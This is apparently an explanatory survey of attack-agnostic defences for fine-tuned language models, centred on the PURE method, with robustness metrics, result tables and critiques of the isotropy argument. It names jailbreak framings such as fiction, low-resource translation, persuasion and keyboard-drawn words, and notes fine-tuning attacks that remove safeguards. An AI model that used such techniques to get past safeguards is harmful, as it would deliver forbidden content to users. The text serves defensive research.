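# Attack-agnostic defences against adversarial inputs to fine-tuned language models

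## What is an attack-agnostic defence?

An attack-agnostic defence protects a machine-learning model against adversarial inputs without using examples or details of the attacks it has to resist. An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately written or altered to make a model give a wrong or forbidden output. For example, an attacker might change one word in a favourable film review so that a classifier labels it negative, or present a request for dangerous instructions as fiction so that a chatbot answers it.

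Attack-agnostic defences are designed around the model rather than around particular attacks. Many of them constrain the numbers that the model computes between input and output, in the hope of blocking several kinds of manipulation at once. The obvious alternative is to collect adversarial inputs and train the model on them with the correct answers. This can help against the attacks in the collection, but whoever deploys the model can't control which attacks come next. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that researchers have repeatedly published defences tested against weak attackers, and that stronger attacks have then broken them.

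### From text to hidden representations

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up an embedding for each token, which is a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers. BERT-base, a much-studied model from 2018 with 110 million parameters, has twelve. Each layer recomputes every token's vector using the other tokens' vectors, so "bank" gets a different vector next to "river" than next to "loan". The vectors these layers compute are called hidden representations. A small final component turns them into a score for each label if the model is a classifier, or a probability for each possible next token if it writes text.

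Developers usually train such a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict missing or following words in huge amounts of general text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller, single-purpose dataset, such as labelled film reviews or conversations in which the assistant declines harmful requests. Both stages adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes, to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the outputs are from the correct ones.

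A fine-tuned classifier in effect draws a boundary through the space of hidden representations, with, for example, positive reviews on one side and negative ones on the other. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, describe attacks as a search for inputs that cross such a boundary with minimal changes. Swapping a word alters one embedding, the layers spread the change to the other tokens' vectors, and the final representation can land on the wrong side even though a human would understand the review the same way.

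Research on these defences uses two settings. In the first, a classifier must keep giving the right label when an attacker alters the text. The altered text has to keep its meaning, because if an edit really turns a good review into a bad one, the label should change. In the second, a chat model must keep refusing harmful requests, and an adversarial input that gets it to answer is called a jailbreak. The attacker may rewrite the request beyond recognition, provided that the answer still delivers the harmful content. This difference matters for defences because most attacks on classifiers are small changes to a known input, but only some jailbreaks are.

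### Attack families

An attack family is a group of attacks that change the input in the same way. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) sorts attacks by whether they alter characters, words or whole sentences. Character-level attacks introduce typos and stray symbols, word-level attacks replace words with near-synonyms, and sentence-level attacks insert distracting phrases or restate the text. TextFooler, PWWS and TextBugger recur throughout the literature on classifiers. TextFooler and PWWS swap words, starting with those that matter most to the prediction, while TextBugger mixes word swaps with character edits.

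Another family of attacks appends a string of tokens, often meaningless to a human reader, without changing the original text. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) use three such attacks in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. One draws the tokens at random, and the other two search for a string that makes the model fail.

Chat models face all of these and more. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares eight attacks, including translation into languages with little training data, fictional framing, persuasion and sample dialogues with harmful answers. NIST cites a case in which a chatbot blocks a forbidden word in plain text but misses it when it is drawn as a picture using keyboard characters.

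A defence designed for one family of attacks may do nothing against another. For example, a spell-checker removes typos before the text reaches the classifier, but it doesn't change a correctly spelled synonym that an attacker has substituted.

Much of the theory of robustness comes from image models and does not carry over neatly to text. An image is a grid of continuous values, so an attacker can change every pixel by a tiny amount, and a defender can define a "small" change by its distance from the original. Text is discrete, so there is no word halfway between "good" and "fine". *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) attributes the difficulty of direct transfer from vision to this discreteness and to the fact that chat models write one token at a time. Many defences get around the discreteness by working on embeddings or hidden representations,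 which are continuous.

### What the attacker knows, and how many tries they get

NIST classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, which may include the model's confidence scores or only the final label. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights. Few real attackers have full knowledge, but researchers assume it to test the worst case.

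Defenders build an attack-agnostic defence without knowledge of the attack, but the attacker may know every detail of the defence and design an adaptive attack against it. NIST asks that every mitigation be tested against strong adaptive attacks before anyone relies on it, and this applies to attack-agnostic defences too.

Tampering with a model's weights is a different threat because it changes the model rather than the input. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes fine-tuning attacks of this kind, in which an attacker retrains a model to break its safeguards.

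The number of tries matters as much as knowledge. Attacks on classifiers typically send the model one variant after another until the label flips, and researchers count the queries. Against chat models there is a second effect, because these models usually pick their words partly at random, and the same request can meet with a refusal on one occasion and an answer on the next. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

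$$1-(1-p)^K .$$

Nguyen and colleagues give the example of *p* = 0.01, where one try has a 1% chance of success and 90 tries have about a 60% chance of at least one success, even though the attack itself has not improved.

They also sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an older open-weight chat model, in their original wording and with no attack. The stricter of their automated judges found no successes when the model answered each request once, but found at least one success for half of the requests when it answered each 100 times. The 50% may be too high, because some of the sampled answers were incoherent or off the subject, and picking the worst of 100 answers gives the judge 100 chances to make a mistake. Even so, a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

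### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a model gets right. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test inputs that it still gets right after an attack has tried to change them. For classifiers, the attack success rate is the share of correctly answered inputs that the attack turns into errors. The performance drop rate expresses the loss relative to the starting point:

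$$\text{drop} = \frac{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{clean accuracy}} .$$

The average performance drop rate is the mean of this figure over several attacks.

As an undefended baseline, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base in the ordinary way on SST2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The model's accuracy on unaltered text was 92.09%. They then ran three attacks on the full test set to measure how vulnerable the model was.

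| Attack | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 6.32% | 93.14% | 87 |
| TextBugger | 30.37% | 67.02% | 41 |
| PWWS | 13.78% | 85.03% | 128 |

Out of 1,000 sentences, the model labels about 921 correctly before the TextFooler attack and about 63 after it. The relative drop in accuracy is (92.09 − 6.32) / 92.09, or 93.14%, which is also the attack success rate. The two figures are equal whenever the attack skips sentences that the model already gets wrong. The mean relative drop over the three attacks is 81.73%.

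The model gets one in sixteen of these sentences right under TextFooler, while guessing would get about half right. It does worse than guessing because TextFooler searches for a version of each sentence that the model gets wrong, and for most sentences it finds one within about a hundred queries.

Averaging over attacks also somewhat overstates the model's robustness. An attacker who could run all three attacks on each sentence and keep whichever worked would reduce the model's accuracy to 6.32% or lower.

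The metrics are best read together, because one can improve while another worsens. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (Turbal, Mazur and colleagues, 2025) reports such a case for GPT-2-medium on texts with and without gender bias. Extra training on a related dataset raised clean accuracy from 74.3% to 80.6% and accuracy under attack from 40.8% to 41.0%, but it also raised the attack success rate from 45.2% to 49.1%. The model classified more texts correctly before the attack, and the attack then changed a larger share of those correct answers to wrong ones. Judged only by accuracy under attack, the model would have seemed slightly more robust.

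For chat models, the attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, but this definition is much less settled than the one for classifiers. Howe and colleagues count only requests that the model refused before the attack, which keeps the figure comparable with the one for classifiers. Others count all requests. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) finds that the term's meaning differs between studies and even within them, and that researchers can get a higher rate simply by changing how they count repeated tries toward one success.

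Measuring attack success also requires a judge to decide whether each answer is harmful. Nguyen and colleagues scored translation attacks on three models with two kinds of judge. Keyword matching, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, gave a success rate of 96.0%. A language model that graded how specific and convincing the answers were gave 2.7%. The main reason for the gap emerged when they read 50 answers selected for one of the models, 31 of which merely translated the request back into English. Such a translation is not a harmful answer, but keyword matching counts it as a success because it contains no refusal. If the judge or the number of tries changed between measurements, that change may explain why a defence appears to halve the attack success rate.

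### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training is the standard defence, and the attack-agnostic methods define themselves largely by their distance from it. It trains a model on inputs or perturbations chosen to raise its loss. Written as a formula, with θ for the model's weights, *x* for an input and *y* for its correct label, the aim is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in B(x)} L(\theta; x', y)\Big].$$

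*B*(*x*) is the set of altered versions of *x* that the attacker may use, and *L* is the loss. The inner maximisation represents the attacker, who looks for the permitted alteration that produces the highest loss. *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (John and Behmanush, 2026) gives this maximisation for attacks on image classifiers. The outer minimisation represents the defender, who adjusts the weights to minimise this worst-case loss, averaged over the training data. In practice the two steps alternate. Training finds a harmful alteration for the current weights, updates the weights, then searches again because the old alteration may no longer be the worst.

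Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large model, and the discrete tokens of text make it even harder. Wang and colleagues divide the workarounds into explicit and implicit ones. Explicit adversarial training runs an actual text attack, such as a synonym swapper, and adds the results to the training data. Implicit adversarial training, also called continuous adversarial training, instead shifts the embeddings, where a small step in the worst direction is easy to compute. Latent adversarial training is similar but shifts the hidden representations in a later layer.

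Adversarial training takes more computing time because every training step includes a search. NIST still counts it among the most promising approaches to defending against adversarial inputs, but notes that it tends to lower accuracy on clean inputs.

The defender's knowledge of the attack enters the formula through the set *B*(*x*), so this set matters most to what "agnostic" means. If *B*(*x*) contains every version of a sentence with up to three synonym swaps, the defender has assumed that the attacker will swap synonyms. If it is a small ball around the embeddings, the defender has named no attack, but has still assumed that a real one will move the embeddings only slightly. That assumption is reasonable for a typo, but much less so for a jailbreak that turns a one-line request into a page of fiction.

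### How strong is the claim?

Authors use "attack-agnostic" and its near-synonyms for methods that rest on quite different amounts of information about attacks.

In the strongest sense, an attack-agnostic defence uses no adversarial data at all. Wang and colleagues claim this for their method, which removes the dominant direction from a sentence's hidden representations during ordinary fine-tuning and, they say, introduces no adversarial perturbation, explicit or implicit. Such a claim is about what went into the defence, not how well it works. It can also be false without anyone noticing. Suppose a team trains five versions of a model on clean data, runs TextFooler on each and publishes the one that holds up best. The team never trained the model on adversarial examples, but it used TextFooler to choose the model, so TextFooler counts as a seen attack for that model.

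A weaker definition of "attack-agnostic" allows training with generic perturbations. These are shifts in embeddings or hidden representations, computed from the model's own loss without reference to any text attack. Continuous and latent adversarial training meet this definition. The defender does not need to know whether the attacker will use typos or synonyms, but must choose the size of the perturbation and the layer to apply it to. If the defender tunes these choices by testing against particular attacks, the defence then depends on those attacks.

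In the weakest sense, a defence is attack-agnostic if it is trained on some attacks and tested on others. It is then agnostic only about the held-out attacks, and the result means more when these differ more from the training attacks. TextFooler and PWWS both swap words for synonyms, so if a model trained on one resists the other, that is little evidence that it would resist inserted sentences. Howe and colleagues ran a more demanding test. They trained models adversarially and measured how well the robustness transferred to other attacks and threat models, and it often transferred better in larger models. Held-out attacks are also used to test the two stronger claims, so an experiment that one paper treats as the definition of attack-agnostic may be used in another as evidence for a stronger claim.

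### Does fine-tuning itself make a model easier to fool?

If fine-tuning creates the weakness that attackers exploit, it is the natural stage at which to add a defence. There is some evidence that fine-tuning does create this weakness, though the most detailed study is about a narrower question.

Turbal and colleagues compared two ways of fine-tuning, rather than models before and after fine-tuning. They trained one group of models directly on 600 examples of a target task (detecting hate speech, political bias or gender bias). They trained the other group on 12,000 examples of one of the other two tasks, then on the same 600. They tested ten models, from GPT-2 and BERT up to Phi-2 with 2.7 billion parameters, against TextFooler and a second word-swapping attack, A2T.

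Training on a related task first usually made the models easier to attack. The attack success rate rose in 25 of the 30 combinations of model and task. With only 1,000 test texts per task, a shift of a point or two could be chance, but 18 combinations rose by more than two percentage points and 3 fell by more than two. In a typical worrying case, GPT-2 on gender bias, the attack success rate climbed from 39.7% to 47.8%, a relative increase of 20.4%, while clean accuracy improved from 76.3% to 79.1%, so a developer who measured only clean accuracy would have missed the problem. (The paper's running text attributes the 20.4% figure to hate speech, but its table of results lists it under gender bias.)

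*Decomposed Trust* (2025) reports that fine-tuning base and chat versions of LLaMA-2 for a task often made them more sensitive to adversarial inputs. The effect was larger on a test of ethical judgement under jailbreak prompts, where task fine-tuning pushed the false positive rate of the chat models above 90% in several cases. The chat versions, which had already been trained to follow instructions, were generally more vulnerable than the base versions. The paper's explanation is that this training also makes a model follow an attacker's instructions.

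The studies disagree about the effect of model size. Turbal and colleagues conclude that larger models suffer less from the detour. Across the twelve combinations of training sequence and attack they tried, the attack success rate rose in all twelve for RoBERTa and eight for RoBERTa-large, and in eleven for BERT and nine for BERT-large. But the largest relative rise in their table, 33.5%, was for RoBERTa-large on political bias. In the GPT-2 family, the counts were ten, eleven, six and nine, from the smallest model to the largest. Their biggest models also used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and freezes the rest, so size and training method changed together. *Decomposed Trust* reports the opposite pattern, in which 13-billion-parameter models generally lost more accuracy under attack than 7-billion-parameter ones.

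Howe and colleagues tested the widest range of model sizes, fine-tuning classifiers with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters and attacking them with appended strings. They found that larger models were not consistently harder to attack. On film reviews, the success rate of one attack fell from almost 100% against the smallest model in the Pythia family to under 20% against the largest. On spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Size made no difference on a task that involved comparing the lengths of two words.

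Robustness rose steadily with model size only in the chat setting. Howe and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which the chat models had been through and the classifiers had not. They point to their adversarial training runs, in which larger models needed fewer examples to reach the same robustness, although each example took more computing time.

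## Does removing the dominant direction of a representation make a model robust?

PURE (Purified Representation), a method by Wang and colleagues, uses no adversarial data. It adds a small fixed computation between a language model's last layer and its classifier. This computation removes the direction in which a sentence's token vectors extend furthest. The developer then fine-tunes the whole model as usual with the computation in place.

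In the published tests, PURE makes BERT and similar classifiers considerably harder to fool with word swaps and typos. But removing the dominant direction alone produces only a small part of this gain, and there is evidence against the usual explanation of why it should help.

### How PURE works

For a sentence of *n* tokens, the model's last layer produces *n* vectors of *d* numbers each (*d* is 768 in BERT-base). PURE stacks them as the rows of a matrix *X*. It then applies the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

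$$X=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top .$$

Each *v*ᵢ is a direction in the *d*-dimensional space, at right angles to all the others. The vector *u*ᵢ has one entry per token, which gives that token's share of the direction, and the singular value σᵢ gives the direction's overall strength. The pieces are ordered from strongest to weakest, so *v*₁ accounts for the most squared length in the token vectors.

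PURE subtracts the first piece:

$$X \leftarrow X-(Xv_1)v_1^\top .$$

Each entry of *Xv*₁ is the component of one token's representation along *v*₁. The subtraction removes this component from every token and leaves everything orthogonal to *v*₁ unchanged. Data compression usually does the opposite, keeping the strong directions and dropping the weak ones.

A small example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a sentence has three tokens with the vectors (4, 1), (2, −1) and (2, −1). Then

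$$X^\top X=\begin{pmatrix}24&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix},$$

so *v*₁ is (1, 0), and it accounts for 24/27 of the squared length, or 89%. Deleting it leaves (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, −1). The average of the three vectors goes from (8/3, −1/3) to (0, −1/3).

Running an exact decomposition on every sentence is slow, so PURE uses a randomised one. It multiplies *X* by a few random vectors to find a small set of directions that capture most of the matrix, then decomposes *X* within that set. On MRPC, a dataset of sentence pairs, training with the randomised version took 1.2 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, while training with the exact version took 1.9 times as long. Because the vectors are random, the deleted direction can differ slightly when the model processes the same sentence twice.

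The classifier needs one vector per sentence, not one per token. PURE therefore passes the remaining token vectors through parameter-free self-attention, a fixed formula that mixes information between tokens and has no weights to train. It then averages them, a step called mean pooling, and hands the average to the classifier. (The example above skips the attention step.)

PURE's steps are in place during fine-tuning, which adjusts all the layers below them. The model can therefore learn to keep information about the label out of the direction that PURE removes.

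### Results on eight datasets

Wang and colleagues compared PURE with ordinary fine-tuning and nine other defences on BERT-base. They attacked the full test sets of six datasets with TextFooler, TextBugger and PWWS, which date from 2018 to 2020. The tasks are to classify film reviews (SST2 and MR) or product reviews (CR) as positive or negative, tell subjective sentences from objective ones (SUBJ), recognise paraphrases (MRPC), and decide whether one sentence follows from another (SICK).

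| Dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, PURE | Average drop, ordinary | Average drop, PURE | Average drop, best other defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 92.09% | 90.88% | 81.73% | 58.35% | 69.83% |
| SUBJ | 97.40% | 96.75% | 55.37% | 23.62% | 34.30% |
| CR | 92.28% | 88.82% | 81.46% | 51.69% | 64.43% |
| MR | 85.64% | 85.64% | 83.09% | 62.03% | 72.15% |
| MRPC | 84.40% | 82.20% | 96.06% | 78.89% | 79.07% |
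| SICK | 86.93% | 84.32% | 72.26% | 53.85% | 57.18% |

PURE had the smallest average drop on all six datasets, though on MRPC it was nearly tied with a synonym-based defence. On SST2 it also did better than training on up to five times as much data with adversarial examples added. The SST2 test set has 1,821 sentences, so a 23-percentage-point reduction in the average drop is far too large to be sampling noise.

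Most of these attacks still succeed against the defended model. On SST2, accuracy under attack rose by 17 to 24 points, but only to 30.37% under TextFooler, 47.17% under TextBugger and 36.02% under PWWS, all below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. TextFooler needed 134 queries per sentence instead of 87, a modest increase for an attacker. SUBJ is the only dataset on which the model stayed above 50% under all three attacks.

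The other two datasets contain multiple-choice questions that test common sense, and the paper uses only the TextFooler attack on them. On SIQA, with three options per question, accuracy under attack rose from 3.68% to 11.62%. On CSQA, with five options, it rose from 3.28% to 7.61%. Clean accuracy fell by one to two points on each.

Part of the gain remained when Wang and colleagues trained models on one review dataset and attacked them on another. Across four such pairings, PURE's average drop was 13 to 24 points smaller than that of ordinary fine-tuning. In two of them, a defence based on random synonym substitution did better than PURE. The experiment used the same three attacks throughout, so it tests whether the gain extends to new text but not whether it extends to new attacks.

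### Which part of PURE does the work?

Wang and colleagues also tested the deletion and the attention step separately. The first column of the table below shows clean accuracy, and the others show accuracy under attack.

| Version | SST2, clean | SST2, TextFooler | SST2, TextBugger | SST2, PWWS | MRPC, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 92.09% | 6.32% | 30.37% | 13.78% | 2.32% |
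| Deletion only | 91.71% | 10.27% | 35.15% | 16.75% | 7.83% |
| Attention only | 91.98% | 16.09% | 40.20% | 21.75% | 12.35% |
| Both | 90.88% | 30.37% | 47.17% | 36.02% | 17.22% |

Deleting the dominant direction adds about 4 points against TextFooler on SST2, and the attention step adds about 10. The attention step alone beats deletion alone under every attack on both datasets, although the argument for PURE is based on the deletion.

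Deletion and the attention step together add 24 points on SST2, much more than the sum of their separate effects. On MRPC they add 15, which is about the sum. Deletion therefore helps more when combined with the attention step, at least on SST2, where it raises accuracy under TextFooler from 16.09% to 30.37%. Why the two reinforce each other on SST2 but not on MRPC is an open question.

The defence also works better with a randomised decomposition than with an exact one. This is odd if the benefit comes from deleting *v*₁, because the exact method deletes *v*₁ more precisely. On SST2, the exact version's accuracy under TextFooler was 24.49%, six points lower than the randomised version's. On MRPC it was 3.86%, barely better than with no defence, and clean accuracy was only 75.77%.

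Wang and colleagues suggest that randomness acts as a mild constraint during training and makes the model less predictable for an attacker. If the benefit comes from unpredictability, an attacker might remove much of it by repeating each query and averaging the answers. Training with the exact method may also have gone badly, because the gradients of a singular value decomposition become unstable when two singular values are close. The low clean accuracy on MRPC is consistent with this third explanation.

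The paper's figures for the size of this effect are inconsistent. The accuracies above imply that the exact version reduced the average drop on MRPC by about 3 points, but the paper's running-time comparison lists the same reduction as 13.66 points. The paper also reports the randomised version's clean accuracy on SST2 as 90.88% in one table and 91.76% in another.

It is also unclear how attack-agnostic the SST2 result is. PURE has two settings, the number of random vectors and the strength of the attention step. The paper compares several values of each on SST2 under all three attacks, and adopts the values that did best against TextFooler and PWWS. Clean accuracy alone would have favoured a different number of random vectors. The three attacks therefore count as seen attacks for this result.

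The choice affected the size of the gain, but the other settings still raised accuracy under TextFooler from the undefended 6.32% to between 17.46% and 27.84%.

### The argument from isotropy

A set of vectors is isotropic if it spreads evenly over all directions. Language models' representations are far from isotropic. In *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, Rudman and Eickhoff (2023) describe broad agreement that a few dimensions with very high variance dominate these representations.

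Wang and colleagues use this unevenness to explain PURE. Frequent words such as "the" tend to line up with the dominant direction, so Wang and colleagues argue that this direction holds mostly common information that is of little use for identifying the label but gives attackers a predictable target. Removing it should make the space more even. They hypothesise that a more even space has fewer weak spots where a small change moves a sentence across the decision boundary.

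Rudman and Eickhoff found, to the contrary, that *less* isotropy tends to improve performance. They fine-tuned BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT on nine tasks, adding a loss term that pushed isotropy up or down. Performance generally fell as isotropy rose. Lowering isotropy beat ordinary fine-tuning in 21 of the 27 model-task combinations, but the gains never exceeded 1.3 points and were often smaller than the variation between training runs. Their explanation is that a good classifier gathers the examples of each class into a tight cluster, and spreading representations evenly works against this.

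They measured performance on unaltered text only, so a defence that makes the space more even could still lose some accuracy while gaining robustness. PURE's results are compatible with this, since its accuracy on unaltered text fell on seven of the eight datasets and stayed level on the eighth. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) concludes that the best degree of isotropy may vary by task.

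#### Does the dominant direction hold only noise?

In a fine-tuned model, the dominant directions often contain information the model needs for its task. Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space*, studied BERT and RoBERTa on scoring how similar two sentences are. Deleting the 12 strongest directions from BERT before fine-tuning raised its score from 54.14 to 69.20 (the score is a correlation with human ratings, multiplied by 100), but deleting them after fine-tuning lowered it from 84.41 to 82.14. Deleting the 700 weakest of the 768 directions after fine-tuning lowered it slightly less, to 82.93.

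*Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) reports that, in several small models, a simple threshold on one high-variance dimension could do the task almost as well as the full model.

PURE largely avoids this problem because it already removes the dominant direction during fine-tuning. The small loss of clean accuracy suggests that the model learns to store most of what it needs in other directions. Perhaps the gain in robustness comes from removing the easiest cue, and isotropy is a side effect. The classifier would then have to combine several weaker cues, which an attacker would find harder to overturn with a few word swaps. Nobody has tested this explanation against the one based on isotropy.

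#### Does PURE make the space more isotropic?

The paper's evidence that removing the dominant direction makes a model robust is a two-dimensional map of token vectors and a set of similarity scores. In the map, frequent words cluster near the dominant directions in an ordinary model but are spread out in one that uses PURE.

The similarity scores are harder to interpret. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Within a sentence, the average similarity of the tokens rose from 0.592 just before the PURE computation to 0.895 just after it. Wang and colleagues take the rise as a sign of isotropy, but it means that the tokens moved closer together in direction rather than spreading out. Deleting a shared direction would normally lower the similarity, as in the three-token example, where the average between pairs falls from 0.84 to −0.33. The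 rise therefore probably comes from the attention step, which mixes the tokens.

A second score, the anisotropy estimate, conventionally measures how similar randomly chosen tokens are. It was 0.129 in the ordinary model but already 0.002 in the PURE model before the deletion, so fine-tuning with PURE in place had evidently changed the layers below it.

Rudman and Eickhoff reject cosine similarity as a measure of isotropy. It is near 1 whenever the average of the vectors is far from the origin and 0 whenever the average is zero, regardless of the shape of the cloud of vectors. They instead measure isotropy from the covariance matrix, which describes how the vectors vary around their average.

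Different measures may also explain some conflicting results about fine-tuning. *Fine-tuning Pre-trained Language Models for Few-shot Intent Detection* (2022) found that fine-tuning BERT to recognise what a user wants lowered isotropy on every dataset tested. Rajaee and Pilehvar found that isotropy rose on their task, though only from one very low level to another. Both studies used a score that predates the covariance-based one. Rudman and Eickhoff criticise this older score for its sensitivity to the average vector.

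#### Does isotropy cause robustness?

The most direct test so far is *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026), which studied search models that turn each query and document into a single vector and match them by similarity. Among seven such models, those whose document vectors pointed in more similar directions lost more accuracy when queries contained typos or synonyms. On one dataset, the correlation for synonyms was 0.97. Seven models is a small sample, but the correlations for both typos and synonyms had the same sign on all three datasets.

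The researchers then tried to make a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, more robust by spreading its document vectors more evenly. They fine-tuned it with a penalty on similarity between those vectors. Average similarity fell from 0.801 to 0.139 and search quality stayed the same, but the model did not become consistently more robust to any of five kinds of altered query. An even spread therefore seems to be associated with robustness but not to cause it.

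This experiment bears on PURE only indirectly. It altered queries by fixed rules, with no attacker searching for failures, and it spread out the representations of whole documents, while PURE works on the tokens within one sentence. The penalty also acted on cosine similarity, so by Rudman and Eickhoff's argument it may have moved the average of the vectors more than it changed their spread. The experiment still counts against the assumption that a more even space is enough to make a model robust.

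### What is in the direction that PURE deletes?

Wang and colleagues call *v*₁ the top principal component, but PURE's stated formula does not centre the data. Principal component analysis normally centres the data by subtracting the average vector, then finds the direction in which the data vary most. Earlier methods for evening out word vectors also centred them, as Rajaee and Pilehvar describe.

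In the three-token example, the average vector is (8/3, −1/3), only 7 degrees from *v*₁. After centring, the tokens become (4/3, 4/3), (−2/3, −2/3) and (−2/3, −2/3), so all their variation lies along the diagonal, 45 degrees from *v*₁. PURE would therefore delete mostly what the three tokens have in common and leave much of what distinguishes them.

Something similar probably happens in real models. In an ordinarily fine-tuned BERT, the average similarity between tokens in a sentence was 0.794, so the tokens share a large common part, and *v*₁ is likely to lie near it. If *v*₁ matched the direction of the average token vector exactly, deleting it and then mean pooling without the attention step would give a vector of zeros. Deletion alone left clean accuracy at 91.71% on SST2, so enough information evidently survives, but the average that remains may be quite small.

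PURE is meant to reduce how far an attack moves the average of the tokens, but it can also shrink the average itself. Suppose an attack changes the first token from (4, 1) to (5, 1), mostly along *v*₁. The average then moves by 0.33 without PURE and by only 0.10 with it. But PURE also shortens the average from 2.69 to 0.33, so the movement relative to its length rises from 12% to 30%. A trained classifier can magnify its input, so a smaller movement does not by itself make the label harder to change.

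PURE also recomputes *v*₁ for each input, so an attack can change which direction PURE removes. If the first token becomes (1, 4) instead, *v*₁ changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and PURE removes the direction it previously kept. The average after removal moves from (0, −1/3) to (5/3, 0), a distance of 1.70, compared with 1.41 without PURE. This is an extreme case with three tokens and two dimensions. In general, *v*₁ is stable when the largest singular value is well above the second, but can change greatly when the two are close. Measuring this gap on real sentences, and how far *v*₁ turns under successful attacks, would show whether the problem arises in practice.

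The three attacks tested search for inputs that make the defended model fail, so they partly account for PURE, but they were not designed to defeat it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the defence could look for changes that the deletion does not affect. They expect such an attack to be significantly harder to construct and call it a critical next test.

### Why does PURE barely help Qwen2.5?

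Wang and colleagues tested PURE on SST2 with 13 models of up to 494 million parameters. The average drop shrank by 26 points for DeBERTa-large and 23 for BERT-base, but by only 1.5 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, the newest model. They then deleted more directions from Qwen2.5.

| Directions deleted | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under TextBugger | Under PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 93.47% | 5.66% | 34.71% | 16.91% |
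| 1 | 91.43% | 9.06% | 34.27% | 16.91% |
| 3 | 91.16% | 13.18% | 39.81% | 21.86% |
| 5 | 87.64% | 13.73% | 39.32% | 23.56% |

Deleting one direction lowered clean accuracy by two points and improved robustness only against TextFooler. Deleting three improved it against all three attacks with almost no further loss of clean accuracy. Deleting five added little robustness and reduced clean accuracy by another 3.5 points. The best of these results is far below the 30.37% that BERT-base reached under TextFooler with a single deletion. In BERT and the other encoders, however, deleting more than one direction sharply reduced clean accuracy.

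The paper's explanation is based on how the two types of model learn. BERT, an encoder, learns by filling in hidden words from the words around them, while Qwen2.5, a decoder, learns by predicting the next token. Wang and colleagues suggest that encoders rely heavily on nearby words, so an attack disturbs only a few dimensions and deleting one direction can remove much of the disturbance. In larger generative models, they argue, the disturbance spreads across several directions. They cite Timkey and van Schijndel, who found that a single dimension dominates similarity scores in encoders, while three dimensions together dominate them in GPT-2, a decoder.

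The improvement from deleting three directions fits this account, but the other models fit it less well. OPT is also a decoder, yet PURE reduced its average drop by 10.6 points in the smaller version and 13.1 in the larger, compared with only 5.6 for RoBERTa-large, an encoder. Size doesn't explain the pattern either, because DeBERTa-large, which gained the most, has 435 million parameters, nearly as many as Qwen2.5-0.5B. Besides being a decoder, Qwen2.5 differs from BERT in its training data and many design details, and any of these differences could be responsible.

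The explanation also requires that attacks disturb an encoder mainly along the deleted direction and a decoder along several, but the paper does not measure this. One could check it by subtracting each sentence's token vectors before a successful attack from those after it, and calculating how much of the difference lies along the first, second and third directions. If most of the change in BERT lay outside *v*₁, the explanation would fail for the encoders too.

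Wang and colleagues lacked the hardware to test models above a billion parameters, so their experiments also don't show what happens in much larger ones. Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues (2026) have since included a PURE-style component in a combined defence for an 8-billion-parameter model, described in *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks*. The original experiments also cover only tasks with a fixed set of answers. Wang and colleagues warn that in models that write text, the deleted directions may carry the detail that makes writing varied and fluent.

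## Which other training constraints need no attack examples?

PURE constrains a model by deleting one direction from its hidden representations. Other defences that need no examples of text attacks limit the information in those representations, hold the training loss above a floor, soften the target labels, keep the pre-trained output layer, or change how the model averages tokens.

InfoBERT, Flooding-X and label smoothing were each reported between 2020 and 2022 to make BERT-style models harder to fool. Wang and colleagues later compared all three with PURE, using BERT-base and the full SST2 test set. The last column gives the average performance drop, and the others give accuracy.

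| Method | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | PWWS | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 92.09% | 6.32% | 30.37% | 13.78% | 81.73% |
| InfoBERT | 91.93% | 8.29% | 31.41% | 19.00% | 78.72% |
| Flooding-X | 91.76% | 4.12% | 27.62% | 12.63% | 83.86% |
| Label smoothing (adversarial variant) | 91.32% | 18.07% | 42.39% | 22.19% | 69.83% |

Label smoothing reduced the average drop by 12 points, and InfoBERT reduced it by 3. Flooding-X left the model slightly easier to fool than ordinary fine-tuning did.

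### InfoBERT: limiting what the model keeps about each word

A model's representation of a review contains a lot that has nothing to do with the label, such as which of two synonyms the writer chose. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *InfoBERT*, argue that this surplus information is what word-swapping attacks exploit. (They are a different team from the one behind PURE.) Their method fine-tunes the model to maximise

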